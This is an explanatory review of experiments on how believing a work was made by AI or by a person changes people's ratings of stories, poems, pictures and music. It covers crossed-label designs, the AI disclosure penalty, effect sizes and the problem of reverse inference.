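# Perceived and actual authorship: how believing that AI or a human made something changes its rating

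## How can the effect of the believed author be separated from the quality of the work?

People often rate a text, picture or piece of code lower when they believe an AI system made it than when they believe a person did. The AI system's work may be worse, or the belief alone may lower the rating. Experimenters in psychology, marketing and computer science separate these two effects by controlling what evaluators see and what they are told about who made it. The simplest way is to keep the work the same and change only the stated author.

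*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested the effect of the believed author with very short fiction. The study recruited 300 Americans online and gave each of them one of two stories, about 200 words long, both written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Readers were randomly assigned to see a line crediting the story to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", a line crediting Claude, or no author line. Each story's text was the same in every group, so any dependable difference in the ratings must come from the line. Averaged over creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, each on a scale from 1 to 7, the stories scored 4.72 under Taylor's name and 4.52 under Claude's. With 254 usable participants across the three groups, a gap of that size could easily be luck.

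The *actual author* of a work is whoever or whatever produced it, whether a person, an AI system, or both. The *perceived author* is whoever or whatever the evaluator believes produced it. An *authorship label* is a statement shown to evaluators about who made the work, and the *label effect* is the difference in ratings of identical work caused only by changing that label, 0.20 points in the case above. An *AI disclosure penalty* is the drop in ratings of a work, or of its author, when evaluators are told that AI had a part in it. A *human premium* is the rise in ratings when a label credits the work to a person, compared with no label. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses "human premium" more loosely, for any advantage a work gains from the belief that a person made it.

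The measured effect of an AI label can depend on what people are asked to rate, including whether they rate the work or its author. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated news items, travel descriptions, health posts and jokes under randomly assigned labels, although humans had written all of them. Under the AI label, satisfaction dropped slightly, from 3.36 to 3.27 on a five-point scale, and the creator's perceived qualifications dropped from 3.34 to 3.23. Ratings of originality, presentation and trustworthiness did not change reliably.

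### Four designs

In a *blind comparison*, evaluators rate human and AI work without being told who made either, which measures the difference in perceived quality. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* used this design for written replies. Its second and third experiments compared readers who knew who had written the replies with readers who didn't. Across all four experiments, readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate. A blind group alone can't show the effect of labels, and its ratings may still be influenced by beliefs about authorship if evaluators guess who made the work.

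Putting different labels on identical work, as Todasco and Cesare did, isolates the label effect. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), for example, showed 505 people the same news comments labelled as the work of a human, of an AI, or of the two together in either order, with an unlabelled control group. But the actual author never changes in this design. If every text is human-written, the experimenter learns how an AI label affects ratings of human writing, and has to assume that it affects ratings of AI writing in the same way. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe the same problem in research on portraits. Studies that change only the label cannot show whether people respond differently to real and generated faces, while studies that change only the image do not control whether viewers believe it is real or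 generated.

Their remedy was a *crossed design*, which varies the actual author and the label independently, so some labels are false. They recorded 30 viewers' brain activity and eye movements while showing them real and AI-generated faces with no label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human". Other experimenters have used crossed designs to study poems, news summaries and research blog posts. Of the four designs, only the crossed design can measure the quality difference, the label effect and how one depends on the other from a single set of ratings.

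The last design drops labels and asks evaluators to guess the author. Darda, Carre and Cross (2023), in *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence*, gave 228 people a mixture of nineteenth-century Scottish broadsides and imitations by GPT-2, an early language model. The participants could not reliably tell them apart, yet they assigned less value to those they believed were by AI. Guessing resembles ordinary life, where trustworthy labels are rare. But because researchers do not assign the belief at random, the correlation alone does not establish whether readers value a text less because they think AI wrote it or attribute it to AI because they find it poor.

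### Why truthful labels are not enough

It is tempting to skip the false labels and simply compare honestly labelled human work with honestly labelled AI work. Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose four groups rate texts on a seven-point scale:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| AI-written text | 5.6 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
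| Advantage of the AI text | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

The AI text scores 0.6 higher than the human text under either label, and either text scores 0.5 lower under the AI label. These differences nearly cancel when both texts are labelled honestly, so the human text scores 5.0 (top left) and the AI text 5.1 (bottom right). Someone who saw only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the texts are about equally good and that nobody minds AI authorship.

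The same thing in symbols: let A be 1 when an AI wrote the text and 0 otherwise, and let L be 1 when the label credits an AI. All four cells then follow

rating = 5.0 + 0.6A − 0.5L.

When all labels are honest, the actual author (A) and the labeled author (L) always match, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 0.1. A quality advantage of 0.1 with no label effect would fit equally well, as would an advantage of 2.1 with a label effect of −2.0. Separating the two effects requires false labels or texts without labels, however many participants the study has.

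In the table, the AI label also lowers the ratings of both texts by the same amount, which may not happen in real data. If the AI text had scored 5.4 under the AI label, the label would have lowered the human text's rating by 0.5 and the AI text's by only 0.2. A study that used only human texts would then overstate the penalty on AI work.

In a large experiment reported in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers which of two texts was better, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Without authorship labels, raters slightly preferred the AI text in all three categories, choosing the human text 48.8% of the time for rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, 45.0% for news summaries and 48.9% for persuasive essays. With correct labels, the human text's share rose to 64.8%, 60.8% and 63.7%. With swapped labels, it fell to 31.6%, 23.5%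 and 31.6%. The swing between correct and swapped labels, 32 to 37 percentage points, is far larger than any difference between the texts, yet someone who saw only the correctly labelled round would conclude that people write better than the models. The size of that swing may not carry over to other settings, because choosing between two labelled texts probably makes the label more prominent than it would be above a single text.

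In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues later reanalysed, the believed author and the poems themselves affected ratings in opposite directions. The 696 participants rated ten poems, five by poets such as Chaucer and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. Participants who believed that an AI had written the poems rated them lower than participants who believed that a human had, whoever the actual author was, according to the publisher's press release on Nature Asia. Participants who were told nothing about the author preferred the AI poems.

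Crossed designs require evaluators to notice the false label and believe it. In *Know Your Author*, 43 of the 300 readers could not correctly say whom the story had been credited to. Todasco and Cesare excluded them, as planned, but the failures were concentrated in one condition (27%, against 12% elsewhere), and excluding people after random assignment can make the remaining groups less comparable. Belief is harder to check. Mitrevska and colleagues used a pretest to select generated faces that people agreed looked artificial. A viewer who sees "Made by a human" under such a face may respond to the mismatch as well as to the label. They recorded a stronger brain response associated with re-evaluation when the label was wrong than when there was no label.

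### Penalty, premium and the choice of human

Suppose a human-written text averages 5.0 when labeled as human and 4.5 when labeled as AI. These two ratings alone do not show which label caused the 0.5 difference, so a further group rates the text with no label. If that group's average is 5.0, the human label added nothing and the whole difference is a penalty for AI. If it is 4.5, the AI label had no effect and the whole difference is a premium for human authorship. If it is 4.8, the penalty is 0.3 and the premium is 0.2. This distinction matters to authors deciding whether to disclose AI use, because they are usually choosing between disclosure and silence, and only the penalty is relevant to that choice.

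*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), a study that did not involve AI, separated the effect of the author's name from the quality of the work by sending academic reviewers the same finance manuscript under different names. A Nobel laureate, Vernon Smith, and a little-known research associate had written it together, and reviewers saw one name, the other, or neither. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48% of those who saw no name, and 65% of those who saw only the unknown name. The no-name group shows that the famous name lowered the rejection rate by more than the unknown name raised it, which a comparison of the two names alone could not show. When the invitation itself carried the unknown name, the people who accepted were more lenient, which offset part of the penalty. A label that evaluators see before they agree to take part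 can therefore change who does the rating.

Research on AI labels often has only part of this structure. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a random sample of UK adults read a text labelled as AI-generated and the other half read it unlabelled. This design can measure a penalty for AI authorship but not a premium for human authorship. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports signs of a premium. Some participants said they thought better of an author after learning that the text contained no AI writing, which the paper likens to the premium on goods sold as handmade. This evidence comes from 58 written comments, which can't be used to estimate the size of the premium.

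Readers of an unlabelled text imagine an author for it, so it isn't a neutral baseline either. When Todasco and Cesare's participants were asked how long the story had taken to write, their typical answers were 148 minutes under the human label, 6 minutes under the AI label and 75 minutes with no label, which suggests that most of the unlabelled group had a person in mind. Yet that group gave the lowest average rating, 4.37. The differences were not statistically reliable, and the unlabelled version had no author line, where "Anonymous" might have been a fairer match. The baseline presumably also shifts as readers come to expect AI text. The choice of baseline also affects summaries of the literature. De Rooij's meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments), *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, combined comparisons against human-labelled art with comparisons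 against unlabelled art, as PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* describes. Both kinds of comparison include the penalty for the AI label, but those against human-labelled art also include the premium for the human label.

The effect of a human label also depends on which human it describes. Chen and colleagues point out that the human label in the poetry experiment included the name of a known poet, so readers learned the author's reputation as well as that the author was human. Huber and colleagues' study of reviewers shows that reputation can have a large effect even when both candidates are human. Labeling the author "an expert" similarly raises expectations, while "a participant in a prior study" suggests no particular skill and may leave little difference between the human and AI labels. Two experiments using the same texts, with participants who have the same attitudes to AI,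 can therefore find different label effects because one compares AI with T. S. Eliot and the other compares it with an unknown survey participant.

### Size, pathway and condition

Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers usually convert differences to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the ratings. In *Know Your Author* the standard deviation was about 1.42 points, so d = (4.72 − 4.52) / 1.42 ≈ 0.14. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With about 80 readers under each label, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.45. The experiment is compatible with both no label effect and a nearly medium one, so it does not prove that readers don't care about the label.

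A *mediator* is a belief or feeling through which a label is thought to change the rating. Todasco and Cesare tested perceived writing time as a mediator. For one of the two stories, the AI label lowered estimated time by 2.476 units on a logarithmic scale compared with the human label. Each additional unit was associated with 0.401 more points of enjoyment, so the estimated effect through time was −2.476 × 0.401 ≈ −0.99 points. The rest of the label's effect was +1.11 points, so the total was close to zero. A label can therefore have a sizeable effect through one mediator and no visible overall effect. But the evidence that perceived time affects enjoyment is weaker than the calculation suggests, because the study did not randomly assign writing times, and readers who enjoy a story may conclude that it took longer to write.

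A *moderator* is a condition that makes the label effect larger or smaller, such as the reader's attitude toward AI. Readers who felt more positive about AI were more willing to recommend the stories, by 1.17 points per standard deviation of positivity under the AI label but only 0.39 under the human label. The gap between the labels shifts by 1.17 − 0.39 = 0.78 points per standard deviation. Averaging over enthusiasts and sceptics can hide the label's effect on each group.

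### Can evaluators tell without a label?

If participants can recognise AI work, a blind comparison is no longer blind, and participants in a label experiment may not believe false labels. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested whether people can recognise AI work. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants, expressed doubt that people do better than chance, and six, with 916 participants, concluded that they do. The rest took no clear position. Ramos did not calculate a pooled accuracy because the studies differed too much, but concluded that people in general do not reliably do better than chance.

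Accuracy varied by medium. All three estimates for voices were statistically above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Average accuracy, weighted by sample size, was 58% for personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, which evaluators use to judge a person's ability.

That is low, though some of the "no better than chance" findings come from very few people. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, and several studies had eight or fewer. With eight raters, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 22% to 78%. Some studies found higher accuracy. In one small study of conversations, participants identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew in advance that it might be a chatbot, and 52% when they did not. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina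 questions*, readers sorted 320 answers by specialists and chatbots with 83.1% accuracy. In a much larger sample, Chen and colleagues report that the 11,123 people who took a public test on 50 pictures got a median of 60% right.

People also make systematic mistakes when they guess who wrote a text. Participants in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found the AI texts easier to read, but tended to assume that the more readable text of a pair was the human one. Feedback on their answers only partly corrected this assumption.

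When experimenters hide the author, raters mostly can't tell who wrote a text, but they still have suspicions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, raters who saw no labels identified the human text at about chance, but their preferences were still related to their guesses. If evaluators recognise some of the AI work and mark it down for that reason, a blind comparison will understate how good they found the writing itself.

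### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Experiments on labels developed alongside an older line of research on whether people follow advice from machines. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported its best-known finding, which they called *algorithm aversion*. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its advice even when it outperformed humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, *algorithm appreciation*. As *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises their work, people were more likely to follow identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experts were less receptive. Researchers now treat both effects as real and study when each occurs. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites evidence that the uptake of AI advice depends on the domain.

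The largest attempt to reconcile the conflicting findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, such as forecasting a product's sales or dating a painting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) that varied with the domain and the words used for the AI. They argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

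Following advice and judging a finished work are different acts, so a person can prefer a model's estimate of a painting's date and still think less of a painting that a model made. Someone deciding whether to trust a sales forecast cannot yet know if it is right, so the forecaster's identity is much of the available evidence. A reader who has just finished a poem has the whole work to judge, and its text is the same whoever is named as the author. Some finished works are closer to forecasts. Readers cannot check a health article's accuracy just by reading it, for example, so the author's name is some evidence of whether it is right. The experiments also measure different outcomes. Advice experiments typically measure whose recommendation people choose or how far they move towards it, while participants in label experiments rate how good, beautiful or convincing the work is.

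## How much less do people value stories and pictures they are told AI made?

The best available estimate for short creative writing is that people rate it about 6% lower when told AI wrote it. This comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. They preregistered each experiment, recording its design and planned analysis before collecting data. Each participant read and rated one poem or short piece of prose, having been told either that an AI model had written it or that a person had. The texts were the same under both labels.

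The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a statement from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports a pooled effect of d = 0.24 and a statistically reliable drop in ratings in 14 of the 16 experiments.

A d of 0.24 is small. If one reader believes a person wrote a story and another believes an AI did, the first will give it the higher rating about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The text itself matters far more. In the last of the 16 experiments, the AI label lowered a story's rating by 0.39 points, while the most and least popular of the five stories were 2.6 points apart. The d of 0.24 fits reasonably well with *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), which found that human raters had a bias of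 13.7 percentage points against text labelled as AI (Cohen's h = 0.28, a comparable measure for percentages).

### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj and colleagues spent most of the 16 experiments looking for conditions that would remove the penalty. "We really tried at different points to 'break' it," Raj told Dolan (2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

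Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) first thought that readers object most when an AI writes about distinctly human experience. For *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early working paper, they had 1,342 people rate poems ChatGPT wrote about regret, memory and impermanence. Each poem had a first-person and a third-person version that were otherwise almost identical. When the poems were labeled as AI-written, enjoyment of the first-person versions fell from 4.99 to 4.58 on a seven-point scale, while enjoyment of the third-person versions fell only from 4.68 to 4.64.

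This pattern only partly held in a second experiment, with 2,753 participants and prose from GPT-4, a newer model. The label now lowered ratings of creativity and quality by about 0.2 points whether the story was in the first or the third person. It lowered enjoyment by 0.43 points for first-person stories and 0.24 for third-person ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Raj and colleagues count this as a failure to replicate. That seems right for creativity and quality, but the difference in enjoyment went in the same direction in both experiments, so the idea may deserve another test.

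The effect of the AI label did not vary consistently with the kind of character in the story. In one experiment, the label lowered enjoyment of stories about humans by 0.38 points but did not lower enjoyment of stories about aliens (4.55 under the human label, 4.56 under the AI label). Raj and colleagues then rewrote the stories, added robots and ran the experiment again with 3,510 people. This time the AI label lowered enjoyment of the alien stories too. Robot stories lost slightly less enjoyment than human ones, though not reliably, and animal stories lost more on creativity and quality. Each kind of character appeared in only two stories, so a quirk of one story could easily look like an effect of its characters. With this many comparisons, some will also be significant by chance.

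Study 1b, which compared poems with prose and varied the emotional tone, looks at first like an exception to the penalty. In the preregistered analysis, the AI label had no reliable effect on creativity or quality and lowered only enjoyment. But that analysis allowed the label effect to differ between kinds of text, so its main coefficient describes just one kind, emotionally neutral prose. Averaging over all six texts gives a different result:

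| | Human label | AI label | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 5.18 | 4.95 | 4.3% |
| Quality | 5.30 | 5.11 | 3.7% |
| Enjoyment | 4.60 | 4.31 | 6.3% |

The simple correlation between label and rating is reliable for all three measures, so Study 1b found a fairly typical penalty, slightly below the series average. The same choice of statistical model makes the first-person and third-person poems look unaffected in one analysis and penalised in another.

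Among 3,590 people, the penalty for the AI label did not depend on whether they were asked to judge a piece's artistry or its objective quality and coherence. Reading an article beforehand about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities changed what people thought AI could do, but it did not change the penalty. Two further experiments tested whether the label gave readers mixed feelings, so that they saw both more good and more bad in the same text, but it only made them like the text less.

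Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the effect of the AI label significantly more negative in one study, but two replications found no sign of this. The original, Study 3c, had 864 participants and found no reliable penalty when the AI was described plainly. The replications had about 900 people each and found the usual penalty, though one used even more humanising language.

The most practical question was whether readers are kinder to a person who writes with AI than to an AI alone. Raj and colleagues put this to the test with prose by ChatGPT, and then with five winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* short-story competition of 2018 to 2022, which presumably owe nothing to AI. These are the average ratings of appeal:

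| Stated author | ChatGPT prose (665 readers) | Prize-winning human stories (1,572 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.76 | 4.94 |
| An AI model | 5.44 | 4.58 |
| A person using an AI model | 5.32 | 4.64 |

Collaboration earned no credit in either experiment. The differences between the two AI labels are small enough to be luck, and both labels did clear damage compared with a person working alone. The right-hand column also answers the objection that readers penalise AI labels only because the writing under them is mediocre AI prose. (The prize-winning stories scored lower than ChatGPT's under every label, though these were separate experiments and opinions of the prize-winners were much more divided.)

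Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to a loss of perceived authenticity. They compared the AI label only with a human one, so part of the 6.2% may come from people rating work higher when told a human made it. Reputation is unlikely to explain any such increase, because after the first experiment, which credited "a poet", the human author was usually described only as "a participant in a prior study".

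In an early pilot, however, the AI label had no reliable effect on any measure when 1,383 people rated ChatGPT's stories about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the *Mona Lisa*. Raj and colleagues left the pilot out of their pooled estimate because it included non-fiction, and they report that adding it back changes the estimate little. But only half of the texts were non-fiction, and the label effect was no different for the fiction.

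### Ratings and spending

A lower rating does not necessarily mean that people will pay less or read less. In Study 3c, Raj and colleagues let readers give up a ten-cent bonus for another piece of writing. The AI label did not reliably change how many accepted, whether or not the AI had a name and a face. It slightly lowered readers' estimates of what the writing was worth, but not reliably. A yes-or-no choice over ten cents may miss small differences. Writing credited to the AI without a name or face was also not clearly less appealing in this study, so there was less reason to expect a difference in spending.

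Stronger evidence comes from Martin Abel of Bowdoin College and a colleague, who gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work and measured how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. Readers rated the story significantly lower when it was labelled as AI work, but the label made no detectable difference to how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to finish. This was true even among the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. People halfway through a story may care more about how it ends than who wrote it, so the result is weaker evidence of whether they would pick up an AI-labelled book.

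### Could a small experiment miss a 6% fall?

Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of the label on ratings of their two very short stories. This contradicts Raj and colleagues only if the study could have detected an effect as small as the one Raj and colleagues found.

A fall of 6.2% from their human-labelled average of 4.72 would be 0.29 points. There were 77 readers in the human-label group and 83 in the AI-label group, and the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.42. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck from one such experiment to the next, is therefore

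1.42 × √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.22 points.

To count as significant, a difference must be about twice its standard error, which here is 0.44 points, or a fall of more than 9%. If the true fall were 6.2%, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in four. Todasco and Cesare would have needed roughly 370 readers under each label for an 80% chance of detecting it. They acknowledge that their sample was large enough to find medium effects but not small ones.

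The fall they observed, about 4%, is closer to 6.2% than to zero. The two sets of results are compatible, and the larger set should count for more.

The label had a much clearer effect on readers' estimates of writing time than on their ratings. It accounted for about a third of the variation in the time estimates (on a logarithmic scale) and about 1% of the variation in ratings.

Results from so few texts can also depend on which texts were chosen. Average enjoyment of one story, *Firefly Summer*, was 5.44 under the human label and 4.88 under the AI label. For the other, *The Endless Summer*, it was 4.79 under the human label and 4.88 under the AI label. With around 40 readers in each group, this contrast could be chance, but a study using only the first story would have suggested a sizeable penalty for the AI label, and one using only the second would have suggested none.

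### When the AI stories are better

Raj and colleagues held the text constant, so their experiments can't show whether AI fiction is any good. In a 2026 article in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied the actual author and the stated author independently. They recruited 1,682 adults and used six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, and sometimes labeled the stories falsely.

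Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever actually wrote them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People with a more positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI work, as in Todasco and Cesare's experiment.

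The quality of the AI stories thus raised their ratings, while the AI label lowered them. If the label lowered ratings by the 6% that Raj and colleagues found elsewhere, a study that used only accurate labels would have missed both effects. The AI stories' advantage is less general than it sounds, because they were compared with only three human stories, and a different three might have won.

The false labels were probably believable. In two follow-up experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Regular readers of fiction did no better than others, but people with more experience of AI systems did.

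The two press accounts differ on how many stories each participant read in the main experiment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports one, and Il Foglio reports all six. This matters because experiments with pictures suggest that people penalise AI work more when they see it next to work labelled as human-made.

### Pictures

Some of the early evidence on art comes from *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023). In its first experiment, 119 people each rated 28 images in a range of styles. Each participant saw a random half of the images labelled as made by AI and the other half as made by a human. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points overall (reported as d = 0.51). More than 70% of participants said they couldn't have told the two sets of images apart without the labels.

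The figures for pictures (0.51) and stories (0.24) measure different things, so they don't show that the penalty is twice as large for pictures. Each person in Horton's experiment rated images under both labels, and 0.51 is the average gap between a person's ratings under the two labels, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. (The reported test statistic confirms this: 5.52/√119 ≈ 0.51.) That standard deviation was only about 0.35 points, because using each person's own gap removes the large differences between generous and harsh raters. In the story experiments each person saw only one label, so the standard deviation still included those differences. The large d for pictures means that most people shifted their ratings in the same direction, but by a small amount.

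The size of the shift depended on the question:

| Rating | d for the AI label's effect |
|---|---|
| Expensive | 0.57 |
| Skilful | 0.48 |
| Complex | 0.36 |
| Colourful | 0.30 |
| Emotional | 0.27 |
| Liking | 0.25 |
| Inspiring | 0.22 |
| Bright | 0.21 |

The largest effects are on ratings of price and skill, which concern the maker and the market as well as the image. Lower ratings there make sense because an AI system can produce pictures cheaply and in any quantity. It is harder to explain why people rate the same image as less bright when it is labeled as AI-made.

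In their second experiment, Horton and colleagues split 415 people into three groups, which saw the images all with AI labels, all without labels, or all with a warning that some were by AI. The AI labels again made the images seem less expensive and less skilful than unlabelled ones, but no longer significantly affected ratings of colour and complexity. People were also less willing to call the AI-labelled images art, though 87% of those who saw them still accepted the vast majority as art. The warning alone lowered ratings of skill, so doubt about who made a picture can reduce some ratings.

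One reason the first experiment found stronger results is that a comparison can raise ratings of the human work as well as lower ratings of the AI work. Horton and colleagues tested this by showing 405 people two paintings of similar style, described as physical works on sale at a private gallery. When the second painting was labeled as human-made, people rated it higher if the first was labeled as AI-made than if both were labeled as human-made. A preregistered replication with 789 people found the same effect on ratings of creativity. Artists may therefore benefit from the presence of AI art, at least when viewers see the two together and know which is which.

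They also found, unlike Raj and colleagues, that people on average valued art by a person working with AI more than art by AI alone, though less than art by a person alone. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether the results differ because one team studied pictures and the other writing, or because the two teams described the collaboration differently.

De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, covers many more experiments and sorts their measurements by type of response:

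| Type of response | Studies | Results pooled | Average effect of knowing AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory and motor: how the work looks | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and valuation: how it feels, how much people like it | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning: what people make of it | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

Much as in Horton's first experiment, the effects are weaker on what people see and stronger on what they think about the work. All three averages are statistically significant, although the sensory one is based on only six studies.

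De Rooij found substantial *heterogeneity* around the average, meaning that the results differed by more than sampling chance would produce. Some of the variation was associated with the participants' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting in which people saw them, but much of it remained after he accounted for these factors. He concludes that the bias is "unlikely to be a structural phenomenon", meaning that it is probably not a fixed part of how people respond to AI art. A new experiment on pictures could plausibly show a penalty well above or below the average.

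De Rooij interprets the effect of age as a sign of a generational shift. Raj and colleagues found no consistent influence of age, or of familiarity with AI, among readers. The effect of age may differ between art and writing, but the methods also differ. A meta-analysis often has to compare the average ages of whole samples, and samples of students differ from samples of the general public in many ways besides age.

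### Music and genre

The clearest hint that genre matters comes from studies of music. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners but did not calculate an average effect, because the studies' designs and measures varied too much.

The most useful evidence on genre in their review comes from five experiments, with 1,359 listeners in total, that used electronic and classical excerpts composed by people. When researchers credited human-sounding classical excerpts to an AI, listeners liked them less. The same label had little or no effect on how much they liked electronic music. In another experiment, 120 people heard identical recordings of classical piano, described as played by either a human pianist or an autonomous AI piano. They rated the supposed AI performances lower for liking, quality and engagement, but reported nearly the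 same level of arousal.

Pop songs, by contrast, showed no general penalty for the AI label when 64 listeners rated eight AI-generated songs with randomly assigned labels. Songs labelled as AI work even scored higher on positive emotion. Because every listener heard songs under both labels, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a shift as consistent as the one Horton and colleagues found for pictures (d = 0.51, calculated from the difference between each person's ratings under the two labels), even with only 64 people. It could still have missed a weaker one.

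He and Sun suggest that people expect virtuosity and human intention from classical music, whereas they already associate electronic music with machines. They call this explanation provisional because none of the studies measured those expectations directly. The pop experiment differed from the classical ones in genre and also in using songs that AI had actually made. If those songs sounded artificial, listeners may have doubted the human label, and it may have done little to raise the songs' ratings.

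Fiction offers some support for the same idea. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe an experiment by Messingschlager and Appel (2024) in which an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day. The effect was smaller for science fiction, as the researchers had predicted. The results of Raj and colleagues' first experiment with alien characters pointed the same way, but those of their second did not, so alien characters alone are probably not enough for a story to avoid the penalty.

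## Without a label, does the guess about the author shape the rating, or the rating the guess?

When a work has no label, people tend to rate it lower if they guess that AI made it, as Darda and colleagues found with the Scottish broadsides. This result doesn't show whether the guess or the rating came first. The suspicion may lower the rating, or people may dislike the work and conclude from this that a machine made it, which is a *reverse inference*.

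For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues cut published Czech poems at a natural break, had GPT-4.5 write another stanza, and showed 126 Czech speakers either that stanza or the poet's own. Readers guessed whether a human or AI had written the stanza, then said how much they liked it on a five-step scale from "no" to "yes". The AI stanzas averaged 2.0 and the human ones 1.4. Yet stanzas that readers believed to be human averaged 2.3, against 1.0 for those they believed to be AI. Only 45.8% of the guesses were right, so the actual author can't explain that gap. Marklová and colleagues write that readers "penalize" texts they think are AI-generated, but they also say they cannot tell from their data whether the guess shaped the rating or the rating shaped the guess.

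A gap in ratings can arise without any prejudice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader likes half the poems and rates them 6 out of 7, dislikes the other half and rates them 4, and does not care who wrote any of them. The reader then guesses that 70% of the liked poems and 30% of the disliked ones are by humans. The poems "by humans" average 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, and the poems "by AI" average 4.6. A reader with the opposite habit, who thinks only a machine writes so fluently, would produce the same gap in reverse. If that reader also disliked AI, the two tendencies could cancel out and leave no gap in the ratings, so reverse inference can hide a penalty against AI as well as imitate one.

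Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, had 201 people rate images on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants liked the AI images more than the human ones (59.2 against 47.3) and thought them slightly more likely to be human work. But the more strongly they believed that an AI had made an image, the less they liked it, whether or not an AI had made it. Grassini and Koivisto call this a negative bias against AI art, and so assume that the belief came before the rating.

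*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* makes the opposite kind of leap.

In this 2026 study of haiku, readers' impressions again followed the perceived author more closely than the actual one. Because readers could barely tell AI haiku from human ones, the paper argues against the simple explanation that they attributed weaker poems to AI. That doesn't follow, because if the AI haiku were about as good as the human ones, readers who attributed every poem they disliked to AI would also be right about half the time.

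### Comparing raters of the same text

Researchers can remove part of the confusion by comparing different people's opinions of the same text. For the working paper *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024) asked 1,250 Americans to describe either a future society or something they would invent if they only had to think of it. ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrote another 440 texts on the same prompts. More than 3,300 other people then scored 20 texts each from 0 to 10. One group of 1,146 raters knew that AI had written some of the texts and guessed the source of each, with a small bonus for at least 15 correct guesses.

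Raters correctly identified 63% of the texts by people working alone, 61% of ChatGPT's and 37% of Bard's. Bard's texts passed as human as often as the human ones did, but raters found them the least creative, scoring them 4.46 on average against ChatGPT's 7.24. Raters most often suspected AI in ChatGPT's texts, which they found the most creative, so they were not simply blaming AI for bad writing.

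To measure how much suspecting AI lowers a rating, Bohren and colleagues took each rating and subtracted the average that the same text had received from raters who had heard nothing about AI. On this measure, raters who guessed "AI" scored a text's creativity 0.113 points lower than raters who guessed "human". The gap was 0.106 points for originality and 0.208 for usefulness, with no reliable difference for surprise.

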